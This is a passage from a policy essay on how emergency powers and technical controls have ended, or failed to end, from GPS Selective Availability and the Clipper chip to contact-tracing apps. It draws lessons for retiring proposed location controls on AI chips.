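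### Ending an emergency against the president's wishes

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which doesn't go to the president. The Export Control Act of 1949 had a similar provision. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions this way. Congress then changed the 1976 Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against his wishes is now as hard as repealing a permanent law. A chip statute that let Congress end a control by concurrent resolution would conflict with the same ruling.

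Congress ended only one of the 91 emergencies in the Brennan Center's table, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, Trump vetoed the resolution. Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned to office.

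Courts can stop a particular use of an emergency power without ending the emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA doesn't allow a president to impose tariffs, which invalidated two sets of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The ruling was about what the Act permits, so the emergencies behind the tariffs remained in effect. On 24 March Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. If chip owners won a similar case, they would be free of one requirement, but the emergency would continue, along with the president's other powers under it.

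Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Congress and the courts must both do more to restrain emergency powers. Congress is better placed to do so because, as Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, the president's emergency powers come mainly from statutes and not from the Constitution. She and other reformers have supported bills that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. Such a rule would probably end neglected emergencies, since no one would bring them to a vote. It would do less to limit powers that Congress favors, as its seven acts to amend or extend the 1940 export power suggest.

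### Moving the powers into ordinary law

France ended its state of emergency but kept many of the powers. The government declared the emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. Police could search homes without a judge's permission, and the interior minister could place people under house arrest without charge. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

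Two days earlier, President Macron had signed a counter-terrorism law that put milder versions of the main measures into ordinary law. The minister could confine a suspect to a town instead of a house, and police needed a judge's approval to search. Officials could also close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament set these four measures to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

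The judge's approval was a real gain for suspects, and supporters of the law could fairly say that France had returned to normal legal safeguards. But making the powers permanent also made them harder to end, because the government no longer had to return to Parliament every few months and argue that the situation was still exceptional.

The American export controls went through the same conversion in 2018. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that the temporary arrangement was over or nearly over. A government that promised to end an "emergency" location check on chips could keep its promise by making the check a standard condition of export licences. For a chip owner, the end of the emergency therefore matters less than whether chips made afterward must still report their location.

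### Replacement under a new name

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Western allies' joint system for keeping strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It started work around the beginning of 1950 and was not based on a treaty. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

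CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began operating in 1996, and many of the same goods stayed on the lists. In between, the former members mostly went on applying the old lists under their own laws. But the rules changed substantially under Wassenaar. Members have no veto, each decides for itself what to export, and they only inform one another about certain sales and refusals. Russia, which CoCom had existed to restrain, was a founding member. CoCom fails a strict test because a successor took over much of its purpose, but a Russian firm would probably have found it easier to buy a Western computer in 1997 than under CoCom.

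CoCom's closure changed less for American exporters. The 1979 Act lapsed on 30 June 1994, three months after CoCom closed, and President Clinton declared an emergency the same day to keep the regulations in force. Companies still needed licences, even though the danger that had justified the controls had mostly gone. An international agreement to retire chip controls could fail in the same way unless it also obliged members to repeal their own rules.

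Renaming is easier to guard against than most of these problems. A promise that identifies a programme only by its title no longer applies once the programme is renamed. It is safer to describe what the control does, for instance "any mechanism that lets someone other than the owner locate or restrict the chip", and to promise that nothing matching the description will remain.

### Britain's wartime identity cards

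Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, within weeks of declaring war, to help with conscription, security and rationing. The National Registration Act had no fixed end date and would lapse when the government formally declared the emergency over. The war ended in 1945, but the government made no such declaration, partly because rationing continued and other departments had found uses for the register. The police also began routinely asking motorists for their cards.

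In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock in London, and Willcock refused to show his identity card. His lawyers argued in the High Court in 1951 that the emergency was plainly over. The judges upheld his conviction because the Act remained in force until the government declared the emergency over, but they left in place the lower court's decision not to punish him. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law that Parliament had passed for a different purpose, and said this turned law-abiding people against the police.

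A new Conservative government abolished identity cards in February 1952, nearly seven years after the end of the war in Europe. Willcock's case had made the cards an embarrassment, and scrapping them saved money. They also affected almost every voter, as the pandemic restrictions did, and that probably helped even more. Foreign chip owners can't count on pressure from voters, so they would do better with an end condition that doesn't depend on a declaration by the government that holds the power.

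The government kept the register after people were allowed to throw their cards away. The National Health Service had begun using it while the cards were still compulsory, and many people's wartime registration numbers became their NHS numbers.

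## Checking what remains after the authority lapses

Surveillance systems, like Britain's wartime register, tend to leave something behind when they end. Anyone judging a promise to end a chip control therefore needs to know which equipment, code, keys and trained people will remain when the law lapses, and who will have them.

### The US phone-records programme

One American surveillance programme came unusually close to ending completely. In the summer of 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting bulk records of whom Americans called, when and for how long. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, after the underlying powers had lapsed for a day, and the act put new limits on the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. After that, the phone companies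 kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected to a particular suspect. The NSA still received more than 434 million records in 2018 from orders with 11 targets, according to the government's transparency report for that year.

In August 2019 Dan Coats, the departing director of national intelligence, told senators that the NSA had suspended the programme and deleted the records it had acquired this way. The Hill's *Trump administration urges Congress to reauthorize NSA surveillance program* quotes his reasons, which included the programme's cost, its modest intelligence value and problems with the accuracy of the companies' data. The legal basis lapsed on 15 March 2020, after the programme had stopped and the records had been deleted.

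But suspending a programme doesn't dismantle the systems that ran it. In the same letter, Coats asked Congress for permanent authority to restart collection, which would have made little sense if the NSA had lost the means to do so. The phone companies also still had their own records, which they keep for billing and other purposes.

The law's end was also less complete than it looked. In July 2020, Senators Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee asked for confirmation that federal agencies had stopped all surveillance under the expired provisions, which covered business records and "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) replied that the FBI had not used the powers for any investigation that began after the lapse, but had continued to obtain orders in a limited number of older investigations because the sunset clause exempted them.

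That 2020 exemption has no final date. It lasts as long as the investigation does, so a case that the FBI opened in 2019 and never closed could in principle still support a new order today. Section 702's transition clause, by contrast, runs out with the last order. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and a month later Congress was in no rush to restore it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). A chip statute worded like the 2020 exemption would let an agency keep locating a company's chips for as long as it kept a file open on that company.

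The senators had asked about federal agencies in general, but the department answered only for the FBI. It suggested that the senators contact the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or the other agencies themselves about the rest. A chip owner who asks whether a control is gone could easily get a similar answer, which is accurate about one agency but doesn't cover the chip's vendor or an allied government.

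A separate phone-records programme, the Hemisphere Project, shows how little it can cost to restart such a programme. A White House drug-policy office paid the phone company AT&T to search its records for police forces across the country. Wyden (2023), in a letter to the attorney general, described records going back to 1987, with four billion more added every day. The White House office stopped paying in 2013, the year the press exposed the project. The service continued under the blander name "Data Analytical Services", and some regional anti-drug programmes paid AT&T directly. The office resumed funding in 2017 with $300,000. Wyden also lists a pause in 2021, but according to the White House paper attached to the letter, money left over from 2020 covered that year, so the searches apparently never stopped.

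The sums are small because AT&T already had the database. Houston officials told Wyden's staff in 2022 that every request went to a single analyst in Atlanta. If a chip vendor keeps a worldwide record of its chips' locations, an agency that can no longer legally demand that record might be able to buy access at a similar price.

### Interception code that nobody had bought

In the Greek wiretapping affair of 2004–05, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone network, including the prime minister's, using a capability that the company didn't think it had. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

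Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of Vodafone's telephone exchanges, sold a lawful interception system in two parts. One part sat in the exchange and copied calls. The other was management software where staff entered each court-ordered tap. An auditor could compare the taps running in the exchange with those entered in the management software, and any tap without a matching entry was probably illegal. Vodafone had not bought the system, but a routine software upgrade in early 2003 installed the part that copied calls without the management software needed for this audit. The intruders used that part and left no trace in the records an auditor would normally check. Vodafone and Ericsson found the rogue software only in March 2005, after one exchange had begun reporting undelivered text messages.

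*Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator would have to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords to turn the function on. The intruders needed none of that, so a vendor's price for activating a feature is a poor guide to how hard it would be for someone else to use it. Legitimate activation was also quick. When Vodafone later ordered the interception software, Ericsson delivered it in 18 days.

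Vodafone might have been better off with the whole system than with half of it, because the missing half was the part that exposed abuse. Officials who retire a chip control could make the same mistake if they close the oversight office and its audit system while the code is still on the chips, so the audits should stop last.

The Greek case is strong evidence that unused code can be dangerous, but weaker evidence of how often it is. The intruders were exceptionally skilled, and Prevelakis and Spinellis describe major network break-ins of this kind as very rare.

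### Wiretap systems as a target

In 2024, US officials disclosed a Chinese hacking campaign against phone companies, known as Salt Typhoon. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps and hand over call records when police have a court order. According to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), the hackers got into at least nine US carriers and the systems that handle these requests. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests.

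The damage to the most secret systems is less clear. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that an official declined to list which foreign-intelligence systems the intruders had reached. The case also does not prove that the wiretap law caused the breach, since the intruders stole large numbers of ordinary call records too, which they could have done without any wiretap systems. But the wiretap request systems held clues about whom the United States was watching, which are especially useful to a foreign government. The logs of a chip control would be similarly valuable, because they would show where a company's chips are and which of them the authorities suspect.

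The wiretap powers were fully in force during Salt Typhoon, so that case is more about guarding a capability than ending one. A later bipartisan House investigation of three Chinese state-owned carriers is more relevant to endings. Washington had withdrawn the carriers' permission to operate without making sure that their equipment was gone. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigators tie these footholds to the hack.

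### A processor that owners can mostly switch off

Most PCs with Intel processors contain a second, much smaller computer called the Management Engine. It has its own firmware, helps start the machine and can keep running while the PC is asleep. In business computers, it lets a company's IT department manage machines remotely. It is meant to serve the owner, so it is not a chip control, but Intel signs the firmware and owners can't replace it with their own. AMD processors contain a similar component.

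In August 2017 researchers at the security company Positive Technologies described a setting that stops most functions of Intel's Management Engine once the PC has started. Its name referred to the High Assurance Platform, an NSA programme for secure computers. Intel confirmed it had added the setting at the request of PC makers whose customers were evaluating that programme. It said it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it. A few PC makers later sold ordinary customers computers with the engine switched off.

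Even with the setting on, some of the engine's code has to run each time the PC starts, and the rest stays in storage. The setting is in rewritable memory, so anyone who can rewrite that memory can reverse it. Removing the engine completely is much harder, because the PC needs part of it to start. A control built into the code that starts an AI chip would be equally hard to remove, so designers who want the control to end should keep it out of that code from the beginning.

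The setting exists because buyers with enough influence asked for it. Large buyers of AI chips could ask for an off setting too, and they have the most leverage before they pay.

### What a chip control would leave behind

An inventory of a chip control has to cover everything someone would need to run it again. Each item can be dormant, disabled or destroyed. A dormant item works, but nobody is using it. A disabled item doesn't work, but its holder can make it work again. A destroyed item is gone, and someone would have to rebuild it.

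| Item | Dormant | Disabled | Destroyed | Restarting after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers' signing keys | In secure storage, unused | Chips reject them until an update restores them | No copy exists | New keys cost almost nothing, but old chips need an update before they accept them |
| Chips' identity keys | In the chip, but no authority asks for a signature | The authority's registry no longer lists them | No longer in the chip | Usually a new chip |
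| Licence servers | On standby | Off, with backups in storage | No servers, software or backups | Weeks to months |
| On-chip code | Installed but idle | A reversible setting stops it | No longer on the chip | Days, if the update channel works |
| Update channel | Open, but carrying no control updates | Chips refuse control updates until someone reverses a setting | Chips can never accept a control update | New chips |
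| Location landmarks | Running, but sending no queries | Off, or doing other work | No machines or hosting contracts | Days to weeks, on rented servers |
| Logs | In storage, with nobody reading them | Sealed, with an outside body holding the key | No copy exists | Old data is lost; new logs start with the control |
| Trained staff | In other jobs at the same agency or vendor | Team dissolved, manuals in an archive | Staff and manuals gone | Months of hiring and training |

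The times in the last column are rough estimates, because nobody has yet dismantled a control of this kind. Restarting most disabled items requires only changing a setting or restoring a backup. Restarting one of these, or a dormant item, could take hours or days and cost very little compared with the chips.

Whether the control can return depends on which items survive together, so a long list of destroyed ones can be misleading. Suppose a vendor deletes the location code from a million chips, shuts down the landmarks and dissolves the team, but keeps the update channel and its signing key to fix security faults. A government could order the vendor to reissue the old firmware. The vendor would need to sign one file, distribute it and rent some servers, and the control might be back within a month. If the vendor instead kept everything except the update channel, and the chips no longer contained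 the code, the control couldn't return to those chips, however many landmarks were still running.

The update channel is also the hardest item to give up, because owners will want security fixes for as long as they use the chips, and chips that can't accept new firmware can't receive them. A vendor could set up one key for signing ordinary fixes and another for control updates, then destroy the second. This helps only if the hardware rejects control code signed with the ordinary key. Otherwise the vendor can include the control in the next security fix.

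Other items have second uses. Cloud companies rely on a chip's identity key for confidential computing, so an owner may not want it destroyed. A landmark is an ordinary server that can do other work. For much the same reason, the phone companies kept their billing records after the NSA programme ended. For every item that someone wants to keep, the promise should therefore specify who will hold it and what they may use it for.

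The order of dismantling matters because some controls restrict the chip by default. An authority that uses operating licences has to remove the licence check from every chip before it destroys the licence key. A chip that restricts itself when no landmark responds needs new firmware before the landmarks shut down. Chips that are switched off or in storage will miss the update, so the authority may have to keep some keys and staff for longer than it planned. A fixed date for destroying the keys and releasing the staff would prevent the delay from becoming indefinite.

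Deleting every log could destroy evidence. In Greece, Vodafone wiped access logs during an upgrade in July 2005 and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy, and both might have helped investigators. The authority should delete records of where each chip was, which are the sensitive part of a chip control's logs. An outside body should keep the records of what officials did with the control until owners have had time to bring complaints, because those records could be evidence of abuse.

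Each organisation involved, including contractors and foreign partners, should fill in its own copy of the inventory, and a named official should sign it. The signed inventory replaces a vague assurance that a control "has ended" with specific statements, and someone would have to answer for any that turned out to be false. It doesn't prove that no hidden copy of a key exists, and verifying that is a separate problem.

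### Keeping a capability in reserve

There is a serious case for leaving some of this in place. In 2019, Coats asked Congress to preserve the power behind a programme that the NSA had already shut down. He argued that technology changes and that adversaries' habits "will continue to evolve and adapt", so a tool of little use today might be needed later. The same reasoning applies to chips. If a rival state left an agreement on AI development, a government with a dormant control could respond in days, while a government that had destroyed the control would have to wait for new chips to replace those in use.

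A reserve could also make officials more willing to stop. People want to be very sure before they agree to an irreversible ending, and security services rarely have that certainty. The NSA gave up its phone-records programme voluntarily while the administration was still asking Congress to keep the legal power. It might have kept the programme longer if shutting it down had meant losing it for good, though one case can't establish that.

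But a dormant control gives a chip's owner very little of what an ending is supposed to provide. It could be switched back on without the owner ever hearing of the decision, and in the meantime intruders might find it, as they did in Athens. The control needs guarding for as long as it exists, and interest in guarding it tends to fade. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law obliges carriers to protect the sensitive phone information they hold (EPIC, 2025). The commission has since rolled back the safeguards it adopted in response to the hacks, though carriers must still have wiretap systems. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed voluntary telecom security standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026).

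A government could keep the ability to restore a control without leaving it in existing chips. It would remove the code and keys from the chips it has already controlled, but preserve the designs, the manuals and a small team that knows how to use them. It could then bring the control back on new chips, probably over a few years, which would be fast enough for a rivalry that builds up slowly but too slow for a crisis that develops within weeks. To be ready for such a crisis, the government has to leave something working in the chips, and it should describe that control to owners as dormant, because it has not ended.

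## Learning from installed controls that were removed

A few technical controls have been removed from equipment that people were still using. The best-documented is Selective Availability, which let the US military make GPS less accurate for everyone else. The government stopped using it in 2000, decided in 2007 to stop buying satellites with it, and still flies many of the older ones.

### GPS Selective Availability

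The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a US military system that anyone can use for free. Its satellites broadcast the time from atomic clocks, and a receiver calculates its position from when several of these signals arrive. Spirent's *Selective availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users* explains that Selective Availability added a varying error to the civilian clock signal, which military receivers could remove. The error was meant to stop enemies from using GPS to guide weapons.

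*Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, an official summary, predicted that accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. Real receivers often did better. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares two full days of readings from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. The radius containing 95 per cent of the readings fell from 45.0 metres on 1 May 2000, when the feature was on, to 6.3 metres on 3 May, when it was off.

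The military had switched the feature off once before, from August 1990 to July 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Two advisory bodies criticised the feature in a joint study in 1995. Lopez, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes their finding that foreign governments were reluctant to commit to GPS while the Pentagon could tamper with its accuracy. In March 1996 President Clinton promised to stop using the feature by 2006, with a yearly review from 2000.

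The Defense Department wanted a substitute before giving up the feature. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the policy had been to keep it until the military could block GPS in one conflict zone without affecting users elsewhere. He had asked the joint staff for a plan in December 1998. Their review took 14 months, and the last successful test of regional blocking came just before they reported in February 2000. Clinton approved the change in late April. Shortly after midnight in Washington on 2 May, all the satellites dropped the error within a minute or two. Users didn't have to replace or adjust anything. Money called the change "essentially a software fix" that cost almost nothing, and none of the officials at the briefing knew of anyone who opposed it.

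By then the feature did little to limit a well-equipped user. In differential GPS, a ground station at a known location measures the error in the signal and broadcasts a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a service, accurate to a few metres, which corrected the error that another part of the government was adding.

In October 2001 the government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) stated that the United States had "no intent to ever use SA again", but the Air Force still planned to build the feature into its next generation of satellites, GPS III. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force recommended eliminating it permanently, according to Inside GNSS's *Bold Advice*, but two years later the plan had not changed. Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007) describes a new advisory board's meeting that March.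 A NASA technologist told the board that many countries still distrusted GPS because they thought the United States could turn it off at any time. A retired general said the feature could go "with the right set of arguments", which nobody had yet made. The board also heard that rival systems were emerging in Europe, Russia and China, and that the feature made the satellites heavier and more expensive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*.

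President Bush approved the removal of Selective Availability in September 2007, as the Air Force was inviting bids for GPS III. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) said that the removal would not materially improve the system's performance, but would end "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users around the world. Seven years without any degradation had not ended that uncertainty. The feature seems to have lasted that long mostly because it was already in the plans and someone had to argue for removing it. Owners of AI chips should therefore pay more attention to the specification for the next generation of chips than to a statement that nobody intends to use a control.

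The Air Force launched older types of GPS satellite until 2016, and the first GPS III satellite flew in 2018. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS Constellation* shows that 22 of the 31 satellites active in July 2026 were older types. *Space Segment*, an official guide to the satellites, lists "No Selective Availability" only for GPS III and its successor, so the older satellites can presumably still degrade the signal. The United States is very unlikely to do this. GPS had about four million users in 2000, and *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026) puts the number today at more than six billion.

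Regional blocking serves the same purpose as Selective Availability, so by the strict test for expired laws the old control arguably never ended. Almost every user is still far better off, because blocking affects people in a war zone rather than everyone.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip failed before many people had one. The White House announced the chip, which the NSA had designed, in April 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while still letting the government listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of that key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and combine them.

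AT&T was already making a telephone encryption device without any such access. According to a government paper published by EPIC (1993), the company was expected to finish 10,000 of them by 1 April 1993. After the Clipper announcement, AT&T quickly recalled that model and released one with the new chip. According to Crypto Museum, this was the only product line that ever used Clipper.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a retrospective by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, recalls that early critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could read, and why companies would pay for a special chip when ordinary software was becoming good enough. The chip also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that police needed to identify the key, but the receiving device checked that block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks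 until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then make a strongly encrypted call that police could not decrypt.

AT&T made only a few thousand Clipper devices, mostly for government agencies, and the project had ended by 1996, according to Hochschule Campus Wien's *Clipper Chip*. The US standards agency NIST did not withdraw the federal standard behind it until 19 October 2015, when it withdrew the standard as obsolete. *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports the official reason that the standard relied on a cipher the government no longer approved. The legal authority therefore outlasted the control by about 19 years and was removed as part of a routine cleanup.

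Nvidia now cites Clipper in its campaign against compulsory controls on AI chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argues that built-in access creates a single point of failure, and Clipper's flaws support his argument. Clipper is weaker evidence about whether a chip control would go away, because private buyers could refuse Clipper, and did, while a foreign buyer who refused a mechanism under the Chip Security Act would have to buy a different and probably slower chip.

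### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has installed and then removed a control on its own chips. In 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up cards meant for gamers. Nvidia responded with a limiter that slowed mining, first on the RTX 3060 and then on other cards in the RTX 30 series.

Miners could avoid the limiter almost at once. TechPowerUp recounts that Nvidia accidentally released drivers without it and withdrew them, but miners had already copied them. Mining programs later bypassed the limiter too. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

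About four weeks later Nvidia released a driver, version 522.25, that removed the limiter. The release notes didn't mention this, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) points out, and the news came from a Reddit user who had tested a card. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* repeated the test on a related currency, and an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million calculations a second to more than 103 million. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to sell old stock to miners, but PC Gamer found this implausible because mining was unprofitable even at the higher speed.

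Of all these cases, the limiter is technically the closest to a location check in an AI chip's firmware. The same company, Nvidia, wrote the control, and removing it took one file, which owners were glad to install. But it was a commercial lock, and no government wanted to keep it. Nvidia could also have put the limiter back in any later driver. Owners could have protected themselves by staying on the old driver, but that would not work for a chip that stops when its firmware is out of date.

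### Britain's National Identity Register

Britain destroyed its National Identity Register within two months of the law that abolished it. The register held the fingerprints and personal details of people with a new identity card. The previous government had built it to cover millions of people, but it held the records of only about 15,000 cardholders when a coalition that opposed the scheme took office in May 2010.

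The Identity Documents Act became law that December. It gave the government one month to cancel the cards and two to destroy the register, according to the UK Home Office's *ID cards consigned to history*. The government met both deadlines. The cards became invalid on 22 January 2011, and on 10 February the minister Damian Green helped shred the last of about 500 hard disks at an industrial site in Essex. The UK Home Office's *ID card database destroyed* (2011) reports that 100 backup tapes were also destroyed.

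Parliament then received certificates of destruction from the contractors and an account of the costs. *Cancellation of the ID card scheme and destruction of the National Identity Register* (Green, 2011) put the cost of decommissioning and destruction at £375,000, subject to final invoices. Ending or amending the suppliers' contracts cost £2.253 million, six times as much. A government that expects to retire a chip control could save money by agreeing on the price of early termination when it signs the contracts.

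Unlike the wartime register, this one was too small and too new for other departments to rely on. SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011) reports that Green said he had scrapped the cards on principle, but that he still supported biometric residence permits for foreign nationals. That limit on the abolition matters for chip controls, most of which would apply to foreigners.

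### Contact tracing on phones

In 2020 Apple and Google built a system called exposure notification into their phones' operating systems. With the user's consent, nearby phones exchanged anonymous codes over Bluetooth, so someone who tested positive for COVID-19 could alert the people whose phones had been close without naming anybody to a health official. The parallel to a chip control is loose, because users chose to join and got the benefit. But the companies added the feature to phones they had already sold and later removed it the same way, which is probably how a vendor would remove a location check.

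At its height, 28 US states used the exposure notification system, according to PhoneArena's *COVID-19 exposure alerts system shuts down in the majority of U.S. states*. In Massachusetts, 89,000 people used it to alert about 1.8 million others. Most states stopped on 11 May 2023, when the federal health emergency ended and the Association of Public Health Laboratories shut down the shared servers. One app, Wehealth, kept running because it had its own servers (Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications in the US after Public Health Emergency*). It had to stop on 18 September, when Apple and Google turned off the underlying system (Wehealth's *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*). Google removed the settings from Android phones that autumn.

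Some people thought this was a waste. A forum post, *Why have exposure notification apps been mostly discontinued*, argues that the alerts were almost no burden to users and that health authorities should have extended them to other diseases. Apple and Google could probably restore the feature with another update.

Singapore's government ran its own contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, and by February 2021 more than 80 per cent of the population had the app or a small tracking token. Records of close contacts stayed on the device until the user uploaded them to a government server. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the government would use the data only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021 Tan told Parliament that the police could obtain it under their general powers of criminal investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether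 TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). Balakrishnan said he "had not thought of" the criminal procedure code when he gave the assurance (Mothership, 2021).

The government admitted its error within days and brought in an urgent law in February. The law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, such as terrorism and kidnapping, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for officials who misused it. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, says these limits applied "regardless of any other written law". A law that limits the use of chip-location data would need similar wording, because police and intelligence agencies already have general powers to demand records. The police would have had little reason to want the Apple–Google data, since it didn't identify anyone.

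The same law required the government to stop collecting data and delete it once a minister decided the system was no longer needed. Uploads stopped on 26 April 2022, but the government kept people's registration details so it could restart quickly if a dangerous variant appeared. The minister set the end date at 5 January 2024. By 1 February the government had deleted the data and dismantled the servers, according to the same ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police are keeping the data from one murder case indefinitely because someone might challenge the conviction. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an audit to confirm that the rest had been deleted.

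### What the six removals have in common

| Control and scale | Who installed it | Who could remove it | Cost of removal | Law or policy ended | Use ended | Capability ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability: about 4 million users in 2000 | US military | The president | Almost nothing to switch off | 2000; 2007 for new satellites | May 2000 | Not yet; older satellites still fly |
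| Clipper: a few thousand devices | AT&T, with the NSA's chip | AT&T and the government | Unknown | 2015 | By 1996 | Not in devices already sold |
| Mining limiter: many RTX 30 cards | Nvidia | Nvidia | One driver update | No law involved | October 2022 | No; a new driver could restore it |
| Identity Register: 15,000 people | UK Home Office | Parliament | £2.6 million | December 2010 | January 2011 | February 2011 |
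| Exposure notification: up to 28 US states | Apple and Google | Apple and Google | Unknown | May 2023 | September 2023 | Autumn 2023, but an update could restore it |
| TraceTogether: over 80% of Singapore's population | Singapore's government | Singapore's government | Unknown | January 2024 | April 2022 | February 2024 |

Only the Identity Register and TraceTogether ended in law, in use and in capability. Both depended on a central database that the government held, so officials could destroy the essential part without touching anyone else's equipment. Shredding the Register took about seven weeks from the Act, and ending TraceTogether took 21 months from the last upload. The removal of Selective Availability is still unfinished after 26 years because its hardware was in orbit. AI chips will be in their owners' data centres, often abroad, so in this respect they are more like the satellites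 than the databases.

The next table tests five conditions that might explain why these controls went.

| Control | Purpose had visibly ended | Control was failing or bypassed | Controller had a substitute | Powerful group bore the cost | Removal needed few hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clipper | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mining limiter | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes |
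| Identity Register | No | Partly | Partly, in passports | Partly | Yes |
| Exposure notification | Mostly | Partly | Yes, in vaccines and treatments | No | Yes |
| TraceTogether | Mostly | No | Yes, in vaccines and treatments | Partly | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable, and it is easy to find a condition in a case when you already know how it ended. The only condition present in every case is that few people were needed to remove the controls. That condition can't be enough by itself, since American presidents usually renew national emergencies that they could end by doing nothing.

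The sample is also poor. It includes only controls that were removed, so it can't show how often controls with the same features stayed in place. Two of the six cases come from the same pandemic. Even if the six were a random sample of removed controls, a feature found in all of them could be present in only about 54 per cent of removed controls, the lower limit of the usual 95 per cent confidence interval. The cases are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating odds.

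In five of the six cases, whoever held the control no longer wanted it by the time it was removed. In the sixth, the Clipper chip, the government still wanted access to encrypted calls but had left buyers free to refuse the chip.

### How a chip control would compare

A chip control aimed at China would not have a purpose that visibly ends, though one that supports a particular treaty might.

A control installed on AI chips could well fail or leak, as the mining limiter did, because smugglers have strong reasons to get around it. But failure would not necessarily lead to removal. A company loses interest in a commercial lock that fails, whereas officials tend to respond to a failed security control by asking for a stronger one. The Chip Security Act already provides for "enhanced" mechanisms.

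Nvidia and the large cloud companies would bear much of the cost of a chip control, and they are at least as influential as the GPS industry was in 2000. Nvidia's interest in removing the control is less certain, though, now that Nvidia itself requires some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Foreign distrust could also help end a control. It counted more against Selective Availability as rival satellite systems emerged, and a control that drove customers to Chinese chips would give Washington a similar reason to reconsider.

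How many parties must agree to remove a control depends on its design. Nvidia could remove a location check with one signed update, if the law allowed it, and owners would want to install it. If changing a flexHEG's ruleset required signatures from several states, any of them could block the change that ends the control. That requirement also protects owners from a government that wants to add restrictions, so to keep the protection while making removal easier, designers would have to require fewer signatures for lifting restrictions than for adding them.

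Of the conditions for removing a control, the availability of a substitute may be the one its sponsor can influence most. The Pentagon would not give up Selective Availability until it could block GPS regionally, which gave its engineers something definite to build and test. Clinton's 1996 promise to end Selective Availability also set a deadline of 2006, and the military was ready six years early. A government that introduces a location check for chips could likewise name what would make the check unnecessary, such as reliable inspections of data centres, and pay for that work from the start. Chip owners should examine the substitute before they welcome it, because an inspector in the building may learn more about them than a location signal would reveal.

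## Deciding whether the control should be temporary at all

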